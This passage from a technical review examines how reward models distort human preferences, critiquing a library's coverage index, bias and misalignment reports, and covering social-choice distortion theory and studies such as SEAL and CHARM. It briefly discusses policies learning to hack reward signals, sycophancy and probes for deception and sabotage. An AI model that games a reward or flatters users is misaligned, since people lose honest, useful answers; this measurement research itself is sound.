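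The index also doesn't account for how much people care about each quality. Suppose we add a fourth probe, for friendly tone, to the first three, and the model scores the friendlier answer 10 points higher. People might care little about tone and a lot about helpfulness. Friendly tone would still get a D of 0, because it now has the largest difference, while the D for helpfulness would rise from 0 to 0.59. A developer looking for the quality that the model rewards too much would find it at the bottom of the list.

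### The opposite of the theory

A low value of Wang and Huang's index means that the policy will tend to neglect a quality, but in reward-lens a high value is supposed to mean this.

| | Weight-ratio index (Wang and Huang) | Coverage-based index (reward-lens) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality left out of the evaluation | 1 − λ, the lowest value | 1, the highest value |
| Quality rewarded more than people value it | Above 1 | Often 0 or close to it |
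| Human weights | Required | Not used |
| λ, the pull of the evaluation on the policy | Required | Not used |
| Meaning of "evaluation" | The signal that shapes the policy | The test pairs a user supplies |

The last row is the most important. In the theory, a policy has less incentive to be honest if its training signal ignores honesty. But the probes in reward-lens only inspect a reward model and are not used to train the policy, so leaving out the honesty probes does not remove honesty from the reward.

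This mistake appears in the main example in Nadaf's documentation. The code lists helpfulness, safety and honesty, loads ready-made probes for the first two, and gives honesty an empty list. According to a comment beside the code, honesty will have a high index and is "likely to be hacked". But the formula gives any attribute with an empty list a D of 1, whatever the reward model, so honesty would get the same warning even if the model rewarded it exactly as much as people do.

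The warning also depends on how the user labels the tests. The library's sycophancy probe compares an honest correction with flattering agreement, and a user could reasonably label this pair as a test of honesty too. Unless this pair had the smallest difference in the test set, the D for honesty would then fall below 1, even though the reward model had not changed.

### The multiplier for tools

A separate function adjusts the index for AI systems that use tools. It multiplies each D by

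log₂(2^T / (T + 1) + 1),

where T is the number of tools, and caps the result at 1. The idea is that combinations of tools multiply faster than evaluations can keep up. T tools can form 2^T different sets, counting the empty one, while T + 1 grows by only one with each new tool. The logarithm turns this exponential growth into growth that is roughly linear.

| Tools | Multiplier | A D of 0.5 becomes | Lowest D that reaches the cap |
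|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 1 | 0.15 |

With ten tools, the function gives the same value to a quality that started at 0.2 and one that started at 0.9, so it removes much of the ranking that a team would use to decide what to fix first. A D of 0 stays at 0 however many tools the system has, so the best-covered quality never triggers a warning, even though the probes may not have involved tools. The function also counts tools regardless of what they do, so giving a system a calculator and a unit converter has the same effect as giving it email and access to a bank account.

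This multiplier does not follow from Wang and Huang's theory. They count only pairs of tools and leave the index of each unevaluated quality unchanged. The library labels the factor a heuristic, and no data support the formula.

### A forecast without a test

Nobody has yet shown that the coverage-based index predicts anything about a trained policy. The library's plans include an experiment to test this. Researchers would train a reward model with one quality deliberately left out of its evaluation and compute the index. They would then train a policy on the reward model's scores using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and check whether the quality that got worse was the one the index predicted.

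The result would depend on the choice of probes. If the researchers left the missing quality out of the probe set too, its D would be 1 by construction, and the result would only reflect what they had chosen to leave out. A fair test would use the same number of probes for every quality, including the missing one, and choose them before anyone saw the results.

It would also need a second policy for comparison, trained on a reward model with nothing missing, because some qualities may get worse in training whichever reward model the policy learns from. The researchers could also check whether D predicts the damage better than simple pairwise accuracy on the same probes. If D did no better, developers would have no reason to use the more complicated number.

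### The bias report

The same library prints a bias report, which tests more directly whether the reward model gives a higher score to an answer that is longer, more confident, more heavily formatted, more flattering or more repetitive. Each probe has a neutral answer and a "biased" one. In the length probes, the biased answer has the same content at three to four times the length, and in the confidence probes, it replaces hedged wording with an authoritative tone.

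The software subtracts the neutral answer's score from the biased one's and summarises the differences as Cohen's d, which is their mean divided by their standard deviation. A positive d means that the model rewards the biased answer. The built-in probes gave the following results:

| Attribute | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
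| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |
| Repetition | Infinity | Infinity | 1 |

A d of −11.92 could come from a small penalty for flattery, even though psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. This is because d divides the mean difference by the spread of the differences, and with two pairs the spread can be tiny by chance. If a model took 0.10 points off one flattering answer and 0.09 off the other, d would be −13.4. With much heavier penalties of 10 and 2 points, d would be only −1.1. ArmoRM's figure is about twice Skywork's, but this does not show that ArmoRM penalises flattery more.

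The infinite values come from dividing by zero, since a single pair has no spread. They show only that the model scored the repetitive answer higher than the plain one in that one pair.

With only two pairs, a d above 1 or below −1 means that both pairs went the same way, which would happen half the time if the direction were random. On a standard t-test, Skywork's sycophancy result has a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The most striking contrast in the table is that Skywork penalises confidence while ArmoRM rewards it, but the p-value is about 0.2 for each model. ArmoRM's sycophancy result has a p-value below the threshold, at about 0.04, but one such result among eight finite ones is weak evidence.

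The sycophancy probe also confounds flattery with accuracy, because its flattering answer agrees with a false claim while its neutral answer corrects it. A reward model that rewards accuracy and gives no weight to flattery would also score the correction higher. Testing for flattery alone would require pairs in which both answers are equally accurate.

The library's guidance is to treat these effect sizes as indicating only direction. To make reliable claims, a user would need to supply at least 30 pairs for each attribute and calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating d many times on random resamples of the pairs. Other researchers run larger controlled tests of bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026), for example, draws on four established benchmarks.

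Nadaf's documentation includes a sample bias report for a Skywork model. It lists a "significant" bias of +0.34 points per 100 extra tokens, and smaller positive biases for confidence and formatting. The measured results for Skywork are negative on all three. The sample is probably there only to show the layout, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about the model.

Another of the library's reports looks for kinds of misalignment that occur together, such as deception and sabotage. It gave Skywork a systemic-risk score of 1.00 and ArmoRM 0.60. The formula gives up to 0.4 points for preferring misaligned answers and up to 0.6 for correlations between kinds of misalignment. With only two pairs of each kind, the correlations are always 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. A model that never preferred a misaligned answer could therefore score 0.60, the same as ArmoRM.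 The library's caveats describe the correlations as degenerate and place no weight on the absolute scores.

### Looking inside the model

Much of reward-lens examines how a reward model arrives at a score. The two models it was tested on each have 32 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the result, so each model has 64 components. The model gets its score by weighting a set of numbers, and each number is the sum of what the components added to it. This lets the software work out how many points each component contributed to the score, which is called attribution.

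Attribution adds up the components' contributions to the score, but it doesn't show what would happen if a component behaved differently. The library tests this with activation patching. It runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces one component's output with the output it gave for the rejected answer, and records how much the score changes.

On one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, attribution assigned most of the credit in Skywork to the MLPs in the last three layers, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. Patching these MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.3 points, though attribution had not marked it as especially important. This is probably because other paths through the network can compensate for losing a late component, while everything later depends on the early ones.

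Nadaf compared the two rankings of the components with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. The documentation lists this result first among the known limitations and advises users to confirm important claims with patching. It also describes the correlations as "never positive", which is true of the two averages, but two of ArmoRM's three individual correlations were slightly above zero.

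Each average comes from only three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. Patching is also an imperfect standard. The change of 30.3 points is nearly five times Skywork's average gap between a preferred and a rejected answer on helpfulness. Replacing the whole preferred answer with the rejected one would normally lower the score by far less, so the patch may have put the network into a state that no real answer produces. The library includes a separate check for such states.

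The coverage-based index uses only final scores, so the failure of attribution does not affect it. That failure matters more for the weight-ratio index if a team estimates the reward weights from gradients. Gradients differ from attributions, but the team should still check them against tests with altered answers.

Another tool in the library gives more reason for caution. It finds a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, confident answers from unconfident ones, then adds some of that direction and records the new score. In Skywork, adding confidence raised the score by 0.77 points per unit and adding verbosity raised it by 0.91, whereas in the bias report the same model gave lower scores to confident and longer answers. Adding hedging, which is roughly the opposite of confidence, also raised the score, by 0.71 points. The two tools measure different things on very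 few examples, and a developer who ran only one of them would misjudge how certain the answer is.

### A checklist of missing tests

The DistortionReport is more useful as a description of a test set. A team choosing between reward models may not have noticed that it has hundreds of probes for helpfulness and none for honesty. If the report shows no coverage for honesty, the team has a good reason to write some honesty probes before trusting the model. The library can also compare several proposed test sets. Scoring a pair takes seconds on one graphics processor.

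The checklist covers only the qualities that the user types in. If the user doesn't think of honesty, the report has no entry for it and doesn't warn about the omission. Nadaf states that the toolkit cannot guarantee completeness, and that finding no problem is not evidence that there is none.

For this use, a team does not need D at all. The four-probe example fits in a simpler table:

| Quality | Different pairs tested | Pairs in the right order | Score differences |
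|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Safety | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honesty | 0 | Unknown | None |
| Formatting | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Honesty and formatting both had a D of 1, but the table shows that nobody has tested the model on honesty, while it has failed its only test on formatting. The safety row is the same with or without the formatting probe, and it contains only one pair, so little is known about safety.

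## Theory: what is lost when one score stands for many people

The weight-ratio index compares a reward model with one list of human weights, so it doesn't account for people wanting different things from an answer. A reward model has to give each answer a single score even when people disagree about it. Social-choice distortion measures the resulting loss in average utility, where a person's utility for an outcome is a number for how much they value it.

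### From elections to language models

The measure comes from research on voting. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) considers voters who assign each candidate an exact utility but whose ballots show only a ranking. A voter who strongly prefers one candidate to the next can cast the same ballot as a voter who barely does, so the winner may not be the candidate with the highest total utility. Researchers have since studied the same problem in committee elections, participatory budgeting and matching, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021).

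Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea to language models. Possible answers to a prompt take the place of candidates, and preference pairs take the place of ballots. Each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1. The average utility of a policy, U(policy), is the average over all users and over the answers the policy gives. The social-choice distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all possible populations of users, of

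U(best policy) / U(policy the method produces).

The best policy is the one a developer would choose if they knew everyone's utilities. It gives all users the same answer or the same random mixture of answers. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility they would have had under the best policy. The definition allows the method unlimited comparisons, so a shortage of data doesn't contribute to the distortion.

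Gölz and colleagues also assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(user prefers x to y) = σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))).

The parameter β (beta) is called the temperature, although a higher value means less random choices. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the gap is only 0.2, the user picks the better one 73% of the time.

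### A perfect fit that picks the worse answer

Suppose β is 5 and two groups of users judge two answers.

| | Utility for 30% of users | Utility for 70% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The first group chooses A 99.3% of the time and the second group chooses it 26.9% of the time. Overall, A wins 0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 48.6% of comparisons. A reward model that scores B 0.055 points higher than A fits this exactly, predicting that people will choose B 51.4% of the time.

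This reward model has no calibration error, and no other single score could agree with more of the votes. But a policy that fully optimises the score will give everyone B, for an average utility of 0.14. Giving everyone A would have produced 0.30, about 2.1 times as much. Comparing the scores with crowd votes cannot reveal this loss, because the votes favour B. If the developers kept only the majority label for each pair, a near tie would look like unanimous support for B.

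Calling this a distortion assumes that average utility is the right goal. Someone could reply that B suits 70% of users and the majority should get its way. Others may think the goal should depend more on how utility is shared among users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first.

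### Why comparisons hide strength of preference

The logistic curve flattens as the gap in utility grows. At β = 5, a gap of 0.2 moves a user's choices 23 percentage points away from 50%, and a gap of 1 moves them 49 points. The first group in the example cares five times as much as the second, but each of its members has only about twice as much influence on the result. If the curve were a straight line, the difference in average utility could be calculated exactly from the share of comparisons an answer won. Halpern and colleagues note that for any other curve, two populations can produce identical results yet differ in average utility.

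Suppose that in a second population, every user values B 0.011 more than A. A again wins 48.6% of comparisons, but here B is the slightly better choice. If each user judges one pair, a developer can't tell which population the comparisons came from, even with a billion of them.

A second judgement from each person would help. In the first population, someone who chose A once would choose it again 71% of the time, assuming the two choices were independent. In the second, the figure is 49%. People may remember their earlier answer, so a developer would need to ask about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of user, under some assumptions about the structure of their preferences. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

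In single comparisons, the only evidence of how strongly users prefer one answer is how often they choose the one they value less. They do this less often as β rises, so the worst case gets worse. At β = 50, a user whose values for two answers differ by 0.2 almost never picks the less valued one, and looks just like a user with a gap of 1.

Inferring how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose also depends on everyone having the same β. A careful user who consistently picks a slight favourite will seem to have strong feelings, and a distracted user with strong feelings will seem indifferent. Annotators surely differ in how careful they are, and the model cannot separate this from how much they care.

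### One score as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule, even when people's preferences differ. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers that developers sampled.

This happens because, when the training loss is at its minimum, a small change to one answer's score can't lower it. The average win rate that the model predicts for that answer must therefore equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted rate always rises with the score, so the answer with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score.

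Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but may greatly harm the students who need the money.

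They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so developers can treat a wide range as a sign of disagreement. This could flag the Pell Grant answers for a closer look. But with only one comparison per person, the method can't recover how much each group cares, because two different populations can produce exactly the same data.

Borda counting also explains why the fitted scores depend on which answers developers sample. Suppose the developers in the two-group example add an answer C, which the 30% group values at 0.5 and the 70% group values at 0.6. A wins 31% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 11%. If all pairs are equally common, A's average win rate is 40% and B's is 31%, so the reward model now scores A above B, even though nobody has changed their mind about either answer. Adding many paraphrases of one answer can shift the scores in a similar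 way.

The proof assumes that every answer can have any score, and that developers draw the two answers in each pair independently. A real reward model is a neural network that scores all answers with the same parameters, so changing one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about a simplified version whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even if every annotator agrees on the right order.

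### How large the loss can be

Much of the theory uses one quantity, written here as κ (kappa):

κ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

It is close to β/2 unless β is small, and at β = 5 it is 2.53. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which doesn't use a score but looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's answers. Their results also depend on whether developers limit drift, which is how far training moves the policy from its starting model.

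| Method | Worst case with no limit on drift | Worst case with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least κ | At least κ |
| NLHF | κ | κ |
| RLHF | More than κ, at most 2κ | Can grow exponentially with β |

The first row means that no algorithm can rule out a loss of this size when there are many possible answers. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small group that values one special answer at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and gives the others a tiny positive utility. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the small group so that either answer is equally likely to win any comparison. The data then don't reveal which answer is special, even though its average utility is about κ times that of any other.

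NLHF never does worse than this. For any two answers x and y, the proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines that bound it, which at β = 5 gives

(share of comparisons x wins) − 0.5 ≤ 1.25 · U(x) − 0.493 · U(y).

The same inequality holds if x and y are policies. An NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, so the left side is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times that of the NLHF policy. Gölz and colleagues give the example of people who pick their least valued answer over their most valued one 1% of the time, which implies a β of about 4.6 and a worst-case loss factor of 2.34.

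The proof doesn't work for RLHF because the answer with the best average record can still lose to the best answer head to head. Gölz and colleagues could show only that, without a limit on drift, the loss factor is at most κ², or 6.4 at β = 5. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this bound to 2κ, or 5.1, for comparisons that cover all answers equally. At high β, the bound can't be lowered much further, because the worst case for RLHF is at least about β, which is nearly 2κ.

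NLHF has a better guarantee, but it doesn't do better on every population. In the two-group example it also chooses B, because B wins 51.4% of comparisons, and it loses the same factor of 2.1.

### When the policy has to stay close to its starting point

Developers usually limit drift using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This limit can make RLHF much worse. The following numbers, with β = 5, are adapted from a construction by Gölz and colleagues.

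| | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Answer Y | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Answer Z | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve Z, perhaps because the data came from a stronger model that often produces Z. Y wins 3.6% of its comparisons with Z, because a few people strongly prefer Y, and X wins 3.2% of its own. The reward model therefore scores Y slightly above X. If people compared X and Y directly, 71% would choose X, but the data contain hardly any such pairs.

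This matters only if the policy can't learn to give Z. Suppose the starting model almost never gives Z and splits its answers evenly between X and Y. The limit on drift then keeps Z rare but leaves the policy free to favor X or Y. RLHF produces a policy that gives Y almost every time, though X would have given users about 6.5 times as much utility. NLHF leads to X because it uses the direct comparisons.

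The loss grows exponentially as β increases and the group of supporters shrinks. If developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's loss can have no upper limit, even for a fixed β.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, argues that RLHF is better than these results suggest. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between how often answers appear in the comparisons and how often the starting model gives them. For a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme scores, distortion in a representative case grows roughly as β · B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between those two frequencies. A thousandfold mismatch corresponds to a B of only about 7. If there is no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, as it is for the best possible method.

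Developers can therefore check which models produced the answers in their comparison data. A team is close to the favourable case if it collects comparisons between its own starting model's answers, but may not be if it trains its reward model on a public dataset of other models' answers. Even then, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

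### Why a worst-case bound is not a measurement

κ depends only on β, so two reward models trained in the same way have the same bound, even if one is better than the other. The bound holds for every population, including those constructed as worst cases. If all users had the same utilities, a perfectly fitted score would rank the answers correctly. The theorems assume a perfect fit, so they don't cover the errors of a real neural network.

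Halpern and colleagues give a version of the measure that is closer to the data. It takes the worst case only over populations that could have produced the win rates developers observed. The result can vary between prompts, but it is still an upper limit.

Measuring the actual loss would require utilities with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every utility in the two-group example changes no one's choices, but the ratio falls from 2.1 (0.30/0.14) to 1.1 (1.30/1.14). Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as an answer of no value before they calculate a ratio.

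### Estimates from ratings

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per person. Several methods learned from the comparisons without seeing the ratings. The researchers then used the ratings of people they had held out to estimate how much utility each method lost.

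They did this separately for six overlapping groups, including everyone and groups based on age, gender and coffee expertise. For each group, they divided the average utility of the best single coffee mixture for that group by the average utility it actually got. Their method, GLHF, can serve different mixtures to different groups.

They repeated the study with six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Here the ratings came from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, playing sixteen personas. The table gives the average loss factor for whichever group fared worst.

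| Method | Coffee, rated by people | Answers, rated by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF, one mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF, one mixture for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| GLHF, different mixtures for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so β and the theoretical bound were both infinite, but the measured losses were modest. At β = 4, NLHF's loss factor for the worst-off group of coffee drinkers was 1.27, below the κ of 2.07. This is reassuring about NLHF, particularly since κ limits the loss only for the population as a whole, not for smaller groups.

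But learning one mixture for everyone left the worst-off coffee drinkers with a larger loss than choosing at random would have. It raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed their losses.

In the two-group example, a policy that knew each user's group could give A to the 30% and B to the 70%. Average utility would be 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44, more than any single answer can achieve. The ratio would be 0.30/0.44, or 0.68, which is below 1 because the benchmark only includes policies that treat everyone alike.

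The study did not include RLHF or train a reward model, so it doesn't measure how much utility an existing reward model loses. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Their ratings of AI answers were a model's predictions of how different people would respond, and real people may disagree with one another more or less than the model's personas did.

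### Whose opinions reward models favour

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how closely the scores of real reward models match people's opinions, rather than estimating lost utility. The study tested seven openly available reward models on 493 survey questions from OpinionQA, a dataset based on US opinion polls that includes the answers of 60 demographic groups. It also used PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on conversations with language models.

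For each question, a reward model scored every answer option. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100% using the softmax function, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. The alignment metric compares these with the share of people who chose each option. It runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

Alignment depended mostly on the choice of reward model. For all PRISM respondents together, it ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for Pythia7B. The models differed less in which groups they matched best. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between two models' orderings of the groups averaged 0.67, where 1 means identical orderings. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models tended to be closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education or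 lower incomes. They were furthest from some religious minorities and from people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative.

These results don't necessarily mean that the models favour the views of poorer Southerners. The softmax shares depend on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models. Suppose a group divides 50%, 30% and 20% over three ordered options. A reward model with tiny score gaps would give each option about a third, and its alignment on the OpinionQA metric would be about 0.85. A model that gave nearly all the share to the group's most popular option would get about 0.65. A reward model can therefore get a high alignment score because it barely distinguishes between the options.

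The same effect could explain part of the agreement between models. If several of them produce fairly even shares, they will all appear closest to groups whose members are divided and furthest from groups with strong shared views. Comparing the models with a made-up one that gives every option the same score would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for this effect.

Elle also tried adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt, to see whether the scores would move towards that group's opinions. All three wordings of the description had only small effects, and most models matched the groups' opinions better with no description. Giving a reward model the missing context is evidently not enough if the model hasn't learned to use it. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

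## Observational evidence: scores set against existing human judgements

Elle's comparison used opinions that pollsters had already collected. Researchers also have millions of judgements about AI answers, in training datasets and in the votes of Chatbot Arena users. Comparing scores with these records costs little and covers prompts that people actually wrote. In this kind of study, distortion means that scores depart systematically from recorded human choices, either for answers that share a feature or for answers from one AI system.

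The main weakness of this evidence is confounding, because nobody controlled how the answers differed. Longer answers may also be more complete, so a reward model that scores them higher could be rewarding length or completeness.

### Regressing scores on features of answers

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. It contains 160,800 pairs of answers, and people chose the more helpful or less harmful answer in each pair. They compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained on three other datasets, and the later one on those three plus Anthropic's.

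A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, labelled every answer for 19 features. Two were target features, the values that the dataset's makers wanted to teach: helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn to reward by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted this regression:

r(i, a) = α_i + Σ β_k · x_k(i, a) + ε

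Here r(i, a) is the score of answer a in pair i, and x_k is 1 if the answer has feature k and 0 if it doesn't. The term α_i accounts for whatever the two answers share, mainly the prompt, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β_k, called the feature imprint, estimates how many points the score rises when an answer has feature k and the other labelled features stay the same.

Subtracting one answer's equation from the other's removes α_i:

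r(i, A) − r(i, B) = Σ β_k · (x_k(i, A) − x_k(i, B)) + noise

A pair provides evidence about harmlessness only if exactly one answer has that label. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the imprints of these two target features depend on the other 27%.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, which corresponds to an 89% preference for the harmless answer under the Bradley–Terry formula. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, or from an 80% preference for the eloquent answer to 69%. Training on Anthropic's data evidently moved the scores towards the target values.

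People may like eloquent answers too, so an imprint of 0.81 for eloquence doesn't by itself show a distortion. The regression estimates the reward weights in Wang and Huang's theory but not the human weights. A researcher could estimate those by fitting a second regression to the same pairs, with the human choice as the outcome. If the more eloquent answer won 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, the human weight would be log(60/40), or 0.41 points. The reward model would then give eloquence about twice the weight that people do, assuming its scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale.

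Revel and colleagues also measure how training changed the scores. They treat each pair's two scores as the coordinates of an arrow and calculate the angle between the arrows for the earlier and later models. This measure is hard to interpret because scores have no fixed zero. For example, adding 10 to both scores in a pair scored 1 and 0 turns the arrow by 42 degrees.

### How much disagreement is noise

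The study summarizes its results in an "evaluation report" on the dataset and the reward model. The report lists the features with the largest imprints, the share of pairs the model gets wrong, the share that training turned from right to wrong, and the effect of rewording the answers.

Alignment resistance is 100% minus pairwise accuracy. For the later model it is 26%, or about 42,000 of the 160,800 pairs. The paper's abstract links the 26% to portions of the dataset where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human labels, but the calculation covers every pair.

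| Earlier model | Later model | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

The last column must leave out pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither answer, since they favoured one in only 27% of pairs.

People also disagree about these pairs, so a resistance of 26% is less high than it sounds. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on this dataset. Suppose each annotator has a probability p of choosing the answer that most people would choose. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.63 when p is 0.755. A reward model that always favoured the majority's choice would match a single recorded label 75.5% of the time, so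 its resistance would be 24.5%. If p varies from pair to pair, the expected resistance is higher.

Most of the 26% could therefore be noise in the labels. This doesn't rule out faults in the reward model, partly because a model can memorise some of the noise in its own training data. Resistance also counts errors without showing whether they tend in the same direction.

Other results in the study also suggest noise in the human labels. Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs and often could not tell the answers apart. The reward models made more errors when the rejected answer had good features or the preferred one had bad features. When both reward models' choices differed from the human label, GPT-4 Turbo's label usually matched theirs. But language models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the human label was a mistake.

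To test robustness, the researchers had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Pairwise accuracy on the reworded pairs was 71%, down from 74%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. A 13% rise in the odds would increase a 10% chance of error to 11.2%.

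The finding about sentiment could also change with a different labeller. In the 2024 preprint, Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models relabel a sample of the same answers. All three models largely agreed about harmlessness, but some of their labels for sentiment and eloquence were uncorrelated.

### Comparing whole systems

A researcher can avoid labelling features by checking which AI systems a reward model overrates. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score many systems' answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a public test set. They compared each system's average score with its Chatbot Arena rating, which summarises how often users prefer its answers.

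Systems with higher ratings generally got higher scores, but some were far out of line. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model that other researchers had trained further on preference data. Its arena rating was 1216, against 1272 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The expected share of wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((1272 − 1216)/400)) = 0.42.

Zhu and colleagues compare P with P̂, the win rate implied by the reward model. They get P̂ by converting the score gap on each prompt into a probability with the logistic function and averaging the results. Their measure of distortion is the mismatch degree:

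MD = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

The denominator is the largest possible error, so MD runs from 0 to 1. The formula drops the sign of the error. The win rates in the table assume that every reward model overrated the SimPO system.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Implied win rate for the SimPO system |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 79% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 74% |
| Mistral-RM | 0.528 | 73% |
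| GRM | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 51% |
| People, according to arena ratings | 0 | 42% |

The measure has a problem in that it depends on the scale of a reward model's scores. A model whose scores barely differ, as ArmoRM's do, would give every system a win rate close to 50%. Such a model's MD for this pair would be 0.14, lower than that of any model in the table, even if it ranked every pair of answers wrongly.

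Zhu and colleagues correct the bias by adding a constant to all of the overrated system's scores, chosen so that P̂ matches P. If the score gap were the same on every prompt, lowering the win rate from 79% to 42% would take a constant of about −1.65 points. They then use the corrected scores to relabel pairs of answers from the two systems, and retrain the reward model on those pairs.

Skywork's MD fell from 0.639 to 0.03. Its average on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can spot subtle errors in answers of different styles, rose from 69.9 to 71.5. Retraining on the same answers without the correction gave 70.0, so the correction produced most of the gain. BTRM had little bias to correct, and its average fell slightly.

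Training on real arena votes worked much worse. After a round of training on a public set of 55,000 votes, Skywork's MD was still 0.459 and its RM-Bench average had dropped to 60.4. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such datasets contain too few votes on the systems that need correcting.

A single constant for a whole system ignores differences between types of prompt. On Skywork's scores, the MD for the same two systems ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Using a separate constant for each type of prompt raised the RM-Bench average to 72.3, compared with 71.4 for a single constant in the same experiment.

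The correction also changes how the training labels relate to the overrated system's style. Before it, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the answers labelled better as in those labelled worse. Afterwards the ratio was 0.61. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87. Because both ratios fell below 1, the new labels may teach the reward model to penalise emojis and bold text, although Zhu and colleagues present the change as a reduced reliance on style. We can't tell from Arena ratings whether people want that penalty, because the ratings are for whole systems rather than individual features.

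The comparison also assumes that the two systems' relative performance is the same on arena prompts as on the test prompts. A difference between the prompts could account for part of the mismatch, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of 37 percentage points, particularly since BTRM implied a win rate much closer to the arena's on the same test prompts.

### Good rankings from poor accuracy

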